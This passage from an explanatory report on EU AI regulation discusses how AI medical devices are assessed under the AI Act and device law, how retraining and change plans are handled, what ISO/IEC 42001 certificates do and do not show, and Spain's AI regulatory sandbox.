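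Medical device software that needs a notified body is high-risk under the AI Act, because it falls under a law listed in Annex I and must undergo third-party assessment. *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a guide by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, points out that high-risk status does not change the device's class. A manufacturer that could justify class I would normally avoid both the notified body and the high-risk duties, so it has a strong reason to word the intended purpose modestly.

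Some X-ray software may be high-risk both as a medical device and under Annex III, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, such software follows the procedure in device law. The EU did not expressly specify which of the two start dates applies, so a cautious manufacturer of emergency triage software would prepare for the earlier one, 2 December 2027.

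### What the assessor examines today

The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, usually against ISO 13485, and examines technical documentation. For class IIa and IIb devices, it examines the documentation for a sample of devices. A manufacturer with a dozen similar products could therefore hold a certificate that covers its X-ray software before the notified body has examined the documentation for that software.

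Everything else in the file depends on the intended purpose, which states the diseases, patients, users and setting. Suppose a model detects 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 95% of images without one. In an emergency department where 2% of images show a collapsed lung, 1,000 images would include 20 cases. The model would flag 18 of them and 49 other images, so about 27% of its alarms would be right. In a screening programme where the rate is 0.2%, only about 3.5% would be right, so the same test results could support emergency use but not screening.

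Manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971 for risk management. They identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, add controls, and weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. The hazards here include missed cases, patients wrongly moved down the list, and false alarms that could lead to unnecessary CT scans.

The usual standard for the software life cycle is IEC 62304. It covers requirements, design, testing, version control and the correction of faults, and it requires more rigour the more harm a failure could cause. An assessor can trace a requirement for the display to the code that implements it, but can't do the same for a neural network that detects collapsed lungs, because no particular line of code does the detecting. The assessor therefore has to rely much more on the data and the test results.

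Guidance on the clinical evaluation of software (MDCG 2020-1) divides the evidence into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the software's finding is medically meaningful, that the software produces the right output from its input, and that it does so for the intended patients in the intended setting. For software that flags findings on X-rays, previously collected images are enough for much of this. A trial in working hospitals would be stronger evidence because it would also show whether radiologists respond to the flags. If radiologists labelled the test images from the X-rays alone, the model could score well while repeating their mistakes. A comparison with CT scans might expose those mistakes.

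After release, the manufacturer collects complaints, incidents and performance data under a monitoring plan. It updates its safety report every year for class IIb devices and at least every two years for class IIa. The notified body audits the quality management system at least once a year. The manufacturer is therefore supervised more closely than the credit-scoring firm, which may never hear from an authority.

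### One file for two laws

In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, and the EU's AI Board published joint guidance. *MDCG 2025-6* (European Commission, 2025) is a list of frequently asked questions about how the AI Act interacts with the MDR and the parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices (IVDR), such as blood tests.

Manufacturers may combine their quality management, technical documentation, assessment and monitoring, provided they fully meet both laws. GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices* lists data governance, human oversight and transparency among the topics on which the guidance gives clarity. For the X-ray software, a combined file might look like this:

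| Subject | Device law and the usual standard or guidance | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | ISO 13485 | Procedures for data management and a strategy for complying with the Act |
| Risk management | ISO 14971, on harm to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Data | Mainly the data behind the clinical evidence | Origin, labelling, gaps and bias in the training, validation and test data |
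| Software | IEC 62304 | Automatic logging |
| Use by clinicians | IEC 62366-1, on usability | Human oversight, including the danger of relying too much on the output |
| Performance | MDCG 2020-1, with ISO 14155 for clinical studies | Declared accuracy, robustness and consistent performance |
| Monitoring | Plan for surveillance after release, with ISO/TR 20416 | Continuing compliance with the Act's own requirements |

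Data governance is probably the most valuable addition. Hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with portable machines, and a model trained on these images may learn to recognise the machine. Test images from the same hospitals would share the pattern, so the results would look excellent. An assessor who asked where the training images came from and which machines produced them would be more likely to notice the problem.

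Logs would let a hospital find out which version of the software analysed a particular image and what it reported. For human oversight, usability tests already check whether a radiologist understands a flag. The AI Act also requires that the radiologist be able to recognise and overrule a wrong one, which a manufacturer could test with planted errors.

Device manufacturers report injuries through the MDR's incident system. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, they report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The "user" in device law can be an individual radiologist, while the "deployer" under the AI Act will normally be the hospital.

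The 2026 amendments made the joint assessment somewhat stricter. Besides checking compliance with Articles 9 to 15, the notified body must now assess the quality management system against Article 17 and carry out the follow-up audits described in Annex VII. That annex also allows it to obtain data and run its own tests. But the assessment still follows the procedure in device law, which seems to include sampling, so the notified body may not review some manufacturers' AI files until later.

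### Questions, time and capacity

Germany's notified bodies for medical devices wrote a questionnaire for manufacturers of AI devices, and Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, adopted it in 2024. It covers staff competence, intended purpose, data collection and labelling, the choice and training of the model, testing, and monitoring. Manufacturers can see in advance what an assessor is likely to ask, but the questionnaire sets no minimum accuracy, so they can't tell from it what answer would be good enough.

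According to the questionnaire, notified bodies regard a model that is frozen at release as certifiable in principle, but generally not one that keeps learning in use, unless the manufacturer can keep it within validated limits. Otherwise the version in the hospital would soon differ from the one they assessed. *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6*, from the certification group Kiwa, tells manufacturers to first determine whether both laws apply to their product.

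About fifty notified bodies are designated under the MDR. In surveys for the European Commission, they have most often reported needing 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system and product. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes new rules on quotations and timelines, which will not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027. Notified bodies doubt that they have the staff to comply.

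A manufacturer that wants a certificate by 2 August 2028 and expects to wait 13 to 18 months for it would need to apply between February and early July 2027. The Commission's guidelines on combining the two laws are due by 1 August 2027, and its decisions on which AI Act duties to limit are due by 2 August 2027. Many manufacturers will therefore have to prepare their files before they know exactly what the files must contain.

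It is also unclear who may assess AI medical devices. The interim arrangement for existing device bodies covers only those whose notification included checks of their independence and their competence in AI, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital to the amending regulation, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end before the duties begin. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying. If authorities follow the recital, any body still waiting for designation in February 2028 would have to stop assessing these devices.

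### When the manufacturer retrains the model

Hospitals buy new X-ray machines and their patients change, so a model that never changes may become less accurate. Retraining can fix this, but nobody outside the company has assessed the retrained model. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

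Suppose the file that the notified body assessed included the manufacturer's plan for retraining. The plan allows retraining on new images of adults from listed types of machine. Each new version must detect at least 90% of collapsed lungs overall and 85% in every age group, with false alarms on no more than 5% of images without one.

| Change after certification | New assessment under the AI Act? |
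|---|---|
| Retraining on adult images, with every limit met | No, because the original assessment covered it |
| The same retraining without a plan | Only if it affects compliance, which the manufacturer must be able to judge and defend |
| Overall detection rises to 93%, but falls to 79% for patients over 80 | The plan does not permit this version, and releasing it anyway would probably be a substantial modification |
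| The software starts to flag lung nodules as well | Yes, because the intended purpose has changed |
| A hospital retrains the model itself | Yes if the change is substantial, and the hospital then becomes the provider |

The second row is the hardest. Retraining that raises detection from 90% to 92% also changes which patients the model misses and makes the accuracy figure in the instructions out of date. The manufacturer will still say that compliance is unaffected, since the model has only improved. Without limits fixed in advance, the notified body can compare the new version only with the manufacturer's opinion.

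*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a case in which a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become useless. Many clinicians think the system needs a full reassessment, while the provider insists it is the same system.

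Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same only if its function, the requirements for its proper working and the degree to which it meets those requirements do not change. By this test, the triage system has become a new one, unless the provider had planned the changes. Taken literally, the test is too strict for regulators, because even an improvement would create a new system. It still helps by drawing attention to changes that accuracy figures miss. Monitoring accuracy alone would not have flagged any of those overnight updates.

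A plan can also let inadequate versions through for statistical reasons. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the results are independent, a manufacturer that tries ten has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same test images also makes the test less reliable, because developers gradually adapt the model to them. If the plan lets each version be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90% to 80%. Comparing every version with the one originally certified would prevent this gradual decline.

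Under the MDR, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, and the notified body decides what further assessment the changes need. The current MDR has no general exemption for changes planned in advance. A retraining that raises no issue under the AI Act may therefore still need approval under the MDR.

### The American change plan

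The United States has a more developed practice of approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had express authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission if it follows the agreed method.

The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer should also explain whether every hospital will receive the same update or local versions will differ. That explanation would have helped in Ferrario's example, where the provider had sold licences to twelve institutions. If all twelve adapted the model to their own patients, the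 original test results might soon no longer apply to any of the adapted versions.

Annex IV of the AI Act requires broadly the same material, including a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant, so a manufacturer could reuse much of its American plan. But in the United States a public agency approves the plan, while in Europe a notified body chosen by the manufacturer assesses it, and two such bodies might accept different limits. The FDA judges safety and effectiveness, so a plan written for it may also contain nothing on fundamental rights.

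A manufacturer may prefer not to update at all. The exemption for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly, so a company that launches its X-ray software in June 2028 could avoid an AI Act assessment by leaving the model unchanged as it ages.

### What the 2026 amendments did about overlap

Manufacturers had complained for years that they would have to prove the same things twice. European Union lawmakers responded in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 by letting the Commission limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act where product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the rules setting these limits by 2 August 2027, and Parliament or the Council can block them.

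For the X-ray software, risk management looks like a good candidate for a reduced duty, since manufacturers already analyse harm to patients under ISO 14971. Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, but the Commission can limit a duty "to the extent that" the other law is equivalent, so it could drop the part on patient safety and keep the rest. The duties to keep logs and examine training data for bias would be harder to drop, because device law has no equally specific duties.

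The Commission must also ask the standards organisations for standards that help manufacturers satisfy both laws together. Notified bodies will be able to apply once for designation under both laws where device law provides for it, and a body designated under several product laws will need only one designation under the AI Act.

The narrower definition of a safety component matters more for AI inside a larger machine than for the X-ray software, which is itself a device. In an X-ray scanner, for example, a program that limits the radiation dose has a safety function, but one that predicts when the scanner needs servicing normally does not. The amendments also exclude products that need a third-party assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

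The change for machinery goes further, since most of the AI Act will no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the machinery regulation that match Articles 8 to 15 and the Act's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act and receive a presumption of conformity. The matching duties do not include Article 26, so a factory that uses an AI-controlled machine will not have a deployer's duties under the Act.

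### The revision of medical device law

Medical device manufacturers wanted their products moved into the same group as machinery, and Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted for this by a large majority in March 2026. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association. Parliament replaced its March amendments with the agreed text on 16 June. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected the argument to move to the separate revision of the MDR and IVDR.

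The Commission had started that revision on 16 December 2025. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that an evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws to make device law the main framework for medical AI. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would then update device law's safety and performance requirements to take account of the AI Act, and that common specifications would play an important part.

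*Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a Council of the European Union progress report of 5 June, records that several member states supported limiting the AI Act for medical devices, and that some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements in device law.

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee's text largely retains the Commission's proposal. The Council agreed its own position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, after which the two institutions must agree on a common text. Until they do, medical devices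 remain fully under the AI Act, and a manufacturer applying to a notified body in the spring of 2027 must plan on that basis.

### Is device assessment enough for fundamental rights?

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The manufacturer must already demonstrate the software's clinical validity and monitor it throughout its life. The association argues that a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check. It also argues that moving devices to the other group would not reduce oversight, because the same checks would take place under device law.

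This argument is persuasive on patient safety. The MDR requires much more specific clinical evidence than the AI Act does, and a notified body that has assessed many imaging products is well placed to judge it. The complaint about a separate procedure is weaker, because the AI Act already makes its requirements part of the device assessment and the joint guidance allows a single file. The additional work therefore comes mostly from the new content.

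TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members pay for them. But the EU legislature made a similar point in July 2026, describing the AI Act as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency without duplicating product law.

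Bias is the best test of the disagreement. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models trained on large public collections of chest X-rays wrongly reported "no finding" more often for some groups, including women, Black patients and patients on public insurance for low-income people. Missing a disease is a safety failure as well as possible discrimination, so a good device assessor could catch this bias under the MDR by asking for results by group.

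Device law and the AI Act differ when software benefits every group of patients, but unequally. Suppose the software detects 92% of cases in most patients and 84% in a minority, while radiologists alone would find 80% in both groups. Under device law, the manufacturer could argue that the benefits outweigh the risks for each group. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, it would also have to look for the cause of the gap in its data and take appropriate measures against it. The Act sets no maximum gap, so the assessor might still accept 84%, but the manufacturer would have to document what it had tried.

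The AI Act also protects patients less than its supporters sometimes imply. The fundamental rights impact assessment and the right to an explanation apply to Annex III systems, so a hospital using ordinary X-ray software has neither obligation. If device law replaced the Act for medical devices, patients would therefore mainly lose the provider's duties on data, logging and oversight, and the hospital's duties as a deployer. The legislature preserved most of the provider's duties for machinery by listing the articles to copy and setting a date. If it did the same for these devices, the manufacturers' case would be much stronger.

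## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Most providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems will never deal with a notified body, as makers of X-ray software do, but many of their customers want an outside opinion before they buy. Vendors increasingly offer them a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. This management-system certificate is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation's processes meet the standard. It doesn't certify any single product, although some vendors' publicity suggests it does.

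### How the standard works

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants would follow roughly these steps:

1. It decides which of its activities the management system covers and what its own role is, for example as developer, provider or user of AI.
2. Its top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
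3. It sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, then assesses the likelihood of each risk and the consequences for the firm, for individuals and for society.
4. It assesses what the software could do to applicants, both in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse.
5. It chooses controls to treat the risks and compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A.
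6. It writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one.
7. Its management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risks.
8. It monitors the results, audits itself, reviews the whole system and corrects what has gone wrong.

The impact assessment in step 4 is probably the most useful part for the public because it makes the firm consider people who are not its customers, but the firm decides who may see the result. A buyer would learn most from the statement of applicability because it shows which controls the firm decided it did not need.

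### From application to surveillance visit

The firm first asks a certification body for a quotation. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, begins by looking at the scope, the complexity of the AI systems and the number of employees involved in their life cycle. The audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents and judge whether the firm is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and look for evidence that the procedures work in practice. They might pick a recent update to the ranking model and ask who assessed its risks and who approved it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, stage 2 typically lasts one to three weeks.

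If the auditors find an unmet requirement, the firm has to deal with it before receiving the certificate. The certificate is valid for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the two following years. The last steps before certification can go quickly, as LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a Danish software company, shows. Auditdata's statement of applicability is dated 12 March 2026, the on-site audit ended on 2 April, and LL-C made its decision a week later. The first surveillance visit is due by 9 April 2027.

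The auditors may not see information that the client considers too confidential to share, which can include source code and raw data. The client reports any such information before the audit, and the certification body decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without it. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the client's procedures are sound without seeing the training data, but such an audit would not show that the data were representative.

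### Rules for the auditors

Certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, and national accreditation bodies check that the certifiers are competent. Global ACI, an international association, sits above the accreditation bodies. It took over the mutual recognition of accreditations in January 2026, according to TRECCERT, a company that certifies individual professionals. Accreditation is generally voluntary for certifiers, so a buyer should check that the certificate comes from an accredited body.

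ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the specific rules for these audits. An auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of training that covers such audits and recent experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, bias and data quality, and know the legal obligations that apply to AI.

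One year's experience with AI is not much for someone judging how a company controls it, though an audit team can call on technical experts. Experienced lead auditors are also scarce. ISO/IEC 42006 normally requires a team leader to have taken part in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for a transition period of up to two years after 2025, three information security audits are enough.

The final rules for auditors who certify to this standard appeared in July 2025, after some of the best-known certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its accredited certification in November 2024, and Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, followed with its own in January 2025.

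### One certificate read closely

Automation Anywhere sells software that automates office work, including AI agents. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the company is more detailed than many, and fits on two pages. A bank that wanted to use one of the agents to check loan documents could read it as follows:

| Entry on the certificate | What the bank can infer | What it should still ask |
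|---|---|---|
| Automation Anywhere, Inc., at its head office in San Jose | The auditor examined the company that sells the agent | Do other offices that work on the agent follow the same procedures? |
| All AI-based automation products delivered to customers, including agents, in-house models and models from outside suppliers | The agent is probably in scope | Did it exist at the time of the audit, and did the auditor look at it? |
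| Hosting in cloud environments that the company manages | The cloud version is in scope | What about a copy on the bank's own servers? |
| Roles of "AI Provider and AI User" | The company applied controls for supplying and using AI | Which controls apply to developing its own models? |
| Statement of applicability, version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | The company has chosen and justified its controls | Which controls did it exclude, and why? |
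| Valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028 | A-LIGN was satisfied in October 2025 | What did the first surveillance audit find? |

The entry on roles is slightly odd because it omits "AI producer", the ISO/IEC 42001 term for a developer, even though the certificate's scope includes in-house models. A looser use of "provider" might explain this, but the bank would need the statement of applicability to find out. By contrast, HRTech Cube's *Eightfold AI Achieves All Three Levels of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* describes a hiring-software company certified as developer, provider and consumer of AI.

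The bank can infer from all this that in October 2025 an outside auditor found a working system for managing AI risks at the company. This matters because a vendor without one might not notice that its agent had started to misread payslips. The certificate does not show how often the agent misreads them now. A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that any product, process or service is certified, whether in scope or not, and forbids the company to use the certification mark on its products.

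### Differences in scope

Other certificates have different scopes. Auditdata's covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes, so its customers could not infer that an AI feature in one of its products had gone through the same controls. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2026) for ANS, a British IT services company, describes ANS's role as a user of Microsoft's AI tools Copilot and Copilot Studio. Its scope also includes hosting, consulting and training services. A customer who saw only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on the two companies' websites would have no reason to suspect that these certificates differ from Automation Anywhere's.

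Large companies may have only some of their services certified. AWS's announcement named four, including Bedrock, a service for building applications on large AI models. Automation Anywhere's certificate lists both Bedrock and SageMaker, an AWS service that was not among the four, as suppliers. AWS may have widened the scope of its certificate since then. IAS, a company that checks online advertising, widened its own in February 2026 to cover its use of AI in two more products. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the certifications for its commercial products and refers users of its consumer products to a different page.

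It can be hard to tell whether a company is certified at all. In the summer of 2026, the think tank CEPA named OpenAI among the companies that hold the certificate. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, does not include ISO/IEC 42001 among the audit frameworks it lists for each enterprise product. OpenAI might hold a certificate that it does not list there. A buyer should ask for the certificate and confirm it with the certifier.

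### How many certificates exist

There is no good public figure for the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The usual source is the ISO Survey, but its 2024 edition covers 16 other standards, according to a summary by the certification firm Global STD (2025). That edition counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the long-established information security standard. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* introduces the next edition, which counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Any official total for ISO/IEC 42001 would appear in that edition.

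Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release of 6 October by a Malaysian technology provider, gives a much lower estimate of fewer than 400 certified organisations worldwide. The figure is not reliable, because the release cites no source and a low number makes Aventra's own certificate look more exclusive. One can safely say only that many prominent AI companies have the certificate and that the market is still young.

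### From a certified organisation to a lawful system

A buyer who treats the certificate as evidence of compliance with the AI Act is relying on an argument like this:

1. An outside auditor has confirmed that the vendor's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001.
2. That management system covers the hiring tool on offer.
3. A vendor that meets the standard controls risks as strictly as the AI Act requires.
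4. A hiring tool from such a vendor therefore meets Articles 9 to 15.

On its page *Sapia.ai certified to ISO/IEC 42001*, the Australian hiring-software company Sapia.ai presents the certification to recruiters as a sign that hiring AI is well governed and compliant by international standards, and as a way to lower their risk under the AI Act. The company also says it tests all its models for bias, and a recruiter would learn more from those test results than from the certificate.

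The claim that the management system covers the tool is easy to check and, as the ANS and Auditdata certificates show, may be false. The standard lets each organisation decide what its management system covers. It defines "organization" as only the part of a larger entity that is within the scope, so one department of a large company can be certified on its own.

The claim about strictness is harder to defend, because the organisation also sets its own aims. Suppose the hiring-software firm decides that its tool must shortlist women at no less than half the rate of men. In a test, the tool shortlists 40% of the men and 24% of the women, which is 60% of the men's rate, so it passes. The auditor can confirm that the firm set a criterion, ran the test and had a manager accept the remaining risk. An auditor who knows discrimination law might well question the criterion, and the firm's AI policy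 must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but the standard contains no figure that would rule it out. The AI Act has no such figure either, but it lets an authority overrule the firm's judgment.

Even if the vendor's aims are admirable, the certificate does not show that a particular system meets Articles 9 to 15, because the auditor examines the organisation. As with EN 18286, a vendor can follow good procedures and still produce a poor model. The certificate also covers three years, during which the vendor may replace the model several times.

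The European Commission accepts that ISO/IEC 42001 is useful for setting up an AI management system, but it asked for EN 18286 because the older standard's goals and definitions "are not aligned" with Article 17. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad and can concern the firm's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The possibility that a cautious hiring tool will win fewer customers than expected is therefore a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the Act. The standard does address harm to applicants, since it requires the firm to assess consequences for individuals and society, but the firm could still spend much of its effort on risks that have nothing to do with the Act.

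The standard's newer European number may add to the confusion. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition published in May, is numbered EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means that it is a European standard, but that doesn't make it a harmonised standard cited for the AI Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Preparation and procurement

The certificate is more useful as preparation. A certified firm already has people responsible for AI, a method for assessing risks, control over its documents, and experience with audits. It can reuse much of this for EN 18286. For the AI Act, it would need to add a regulatory compliance strategy, the technical documentation that Annex IV requires, and procedures for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Its impact assessment would also be a reasonable starting point for the risk analysis under Article 9.

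CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, because the ISO certificate is recognised worldwide and the European standard has legal effect in the EU. It notes that large companies can handle the duplicated work, while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A small firm that sells only in the EU might therefore do better to start with EN 18286.

In procurement, the certificate can save work for both sides. Without it, a vendor with fifty business customers may have to answer fifty questionnaires about who is responsible for AI and how the vendor handles incidents. CEPA describes the certificate as evidence for "nervous corporate customers" that an outside auditor has examined the company's AI management. A customer could sensibly drop its general governance questions and spend the time testing the product.

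Aventra Group says its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. This would be bad advice for a high-risk system. An employer that uses a hiring tool must still assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works, even if the vendor has been audited. The certificate also can't show whether the tool works on that employer's applicants.

### Certifying a system or its development

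Some voluntary schemes examine AI more directly. The standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, which assesses a particular AI product or service. The French national testing laboratory LNE launched a scheme in 2021 that certifies how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | LNE's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The organisation's management system | A particular AI product or service | The process of developing and maintaining AI |
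| Criteria | Management requirements, with risk criteria the organisation sets | Transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy | Requirements for each stage, from design to maintenance in use |
| Testing | Auditors check how the organisation manages its AI | Assessors compare evidence about the product with the criteria | Auditors check how the developer evaluates its systems |
| Uptake | Many large AI companies | Apparently small, with an early pilot in Vienna | Apparently small, mainly in France |

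The IEEE scheme is more relevant to the buyer of a hiring tool, because the assessor has to consider whether that tool is biased. But its criteria are about ethics and don't cover everything in Articles 9 to 15. Accuracy, for instance, is not one of its four headings. LNE's scheme covers engineering in more depth than ISO/IEC 42001 and would show whether a developer tests its models properly, but it still certifies a process, not the tool. Neither scheme gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

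A product certification scheme can also use a management-system certificate as evidence. ISO/IEC 42006 allows this, so a certifier assessing a product need not repeat checks on the organisation. For a hiring tool, the certifier could accept the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence of its procedures and spend its time testing the model. This would be a better use of the certificate than accepting it in place of testing.

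### Who pays the certifier

The company seeking the certificate chooses the certification body and pays for the audit. A certifier known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one, particularly in a market that BSI itself has described as becoming "crowded".

ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to limit this conflict of interest. A certification body may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, and it may not outsource the certification work. Accreditation bodies can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation if it breaks these rules. The rules prevent a certifier from checking its own advice, but it still has a reason to keep the client happy.

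Auditing can also be hard to separate from advice. BSI (2025) offers a voluntary, "advisory" assessment before the formal audit, in which it compares a company's practices with the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 permits preliminary work whose sole purpose is to establish the scope and the client's readiness, but it prohibits recommending specific solutions. BSI's service can stay within these limits if its staff point out gaps without suggesting how to close them, which is probably difficult when the client asks for suggestions.

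Independent consultants face no such restriction. E Com Security Solutions advertises that every client it has guided was certified at the first attempt. Its service typically takes two weeks and includes setting up the management system, the internal audit and support during the certification audit. Companies apply when they are ready and can correct faults before the decision, so a perfect record does not prove that auditors are lax. The speed is more worrying, because after two weeks a new management system has produced hardly any records of how it works in practice, which stage 2 is supposed to examine. The consultancy also does the internal audit of a system that it has just helped to build.

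Evidence that such incentives matter comes from an experiment with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment alone. Audits of AI management have no equivalent of a pollution reading that someone else can repeat, so lenient judgments are harder to detect.

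Customers who rely on a certificate have little recourse if the auditor was careless. LRQA states on the ANS certificate that it accepts no liability for losses caused by relying on the certificate, except to those who have a contract with LRQA. ANS's customers and people affected by the AI will normally have no such contract.

Like ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, notified bodies charge the companies they assess, but they must examine the particular system and can test it themselves. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who suspects that a hiring tool is biased can question the vendor's procedures but has no duty to test the tool.

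## Trials with real systems in Spain and Singapore

Spain and Singapore have organised trials that start from particular AI systems, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve a company's procedures without running its product. Spain's digital ministry took companies with high-risk systems through the AI Act's requirements before they applied. In Singapore, a government agency, together with a foundation it had set up, paired specialist testers with organisations that use generative AI.

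### Twelve systems in Spain

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which developers build or test systems under a regulator's supervision and guidance. Spain adopted the rules for its AI sandbox in November 2023, before the AI Act was final, and invited applications in December 2024. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) reports 44 applications, from which the ministry provisionally selected 12 systems. *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA* (AESIA, 2025), a guide from the Spanish AI supervisor, reports 41 proposals, perhaps because some applications were invalid.

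The ministry wanted a varied group:

| Area | Systems selected |
|---|---|
| Essential services | Credit scoring from bank transactions (Dedomena); processing of transcribed emergency calls in Galicia |
| Biometrics | Age checks at vending machines (Veridas); facial recognition in crowds (Herta Security) |
| Employment | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs (Adevinta); matching of freelancers with projects (Shakers) |
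| Critical infrastructure | Detection of incidents at transport sites (Imotion Analytics); cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution (Loradix) |
| Machinery | Assistant that answers questions about operating instructions (Airbus) |
| Medical devices | Sleep treatment using wearable sensors (Bit&Brain); automated phone calls to monitor patients (Tucuvi) |
| In vitro diagnostics | Estimates of the risk of diabetes and obesity (Made of Genes) |

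The selection took place more than a year before the European Commission published its draft guidelines on classification, so the ministry had to decide for itself what counted as high-risk. Some of the work may also need adapting. For example, Airbus prepared its assistant to comply with the AI Act, but AI in machinery will fall under the machinery regulation.

### Diagnosis, adaptation and a simulated assessment

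The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI, part of the ministry, ran the sandbox with support from AESIA. Work began in April 2025. Participants received training and consultancy, and in June the State Secretariat appointed 40 independent experts from universities, professional bodies and business to advise them.

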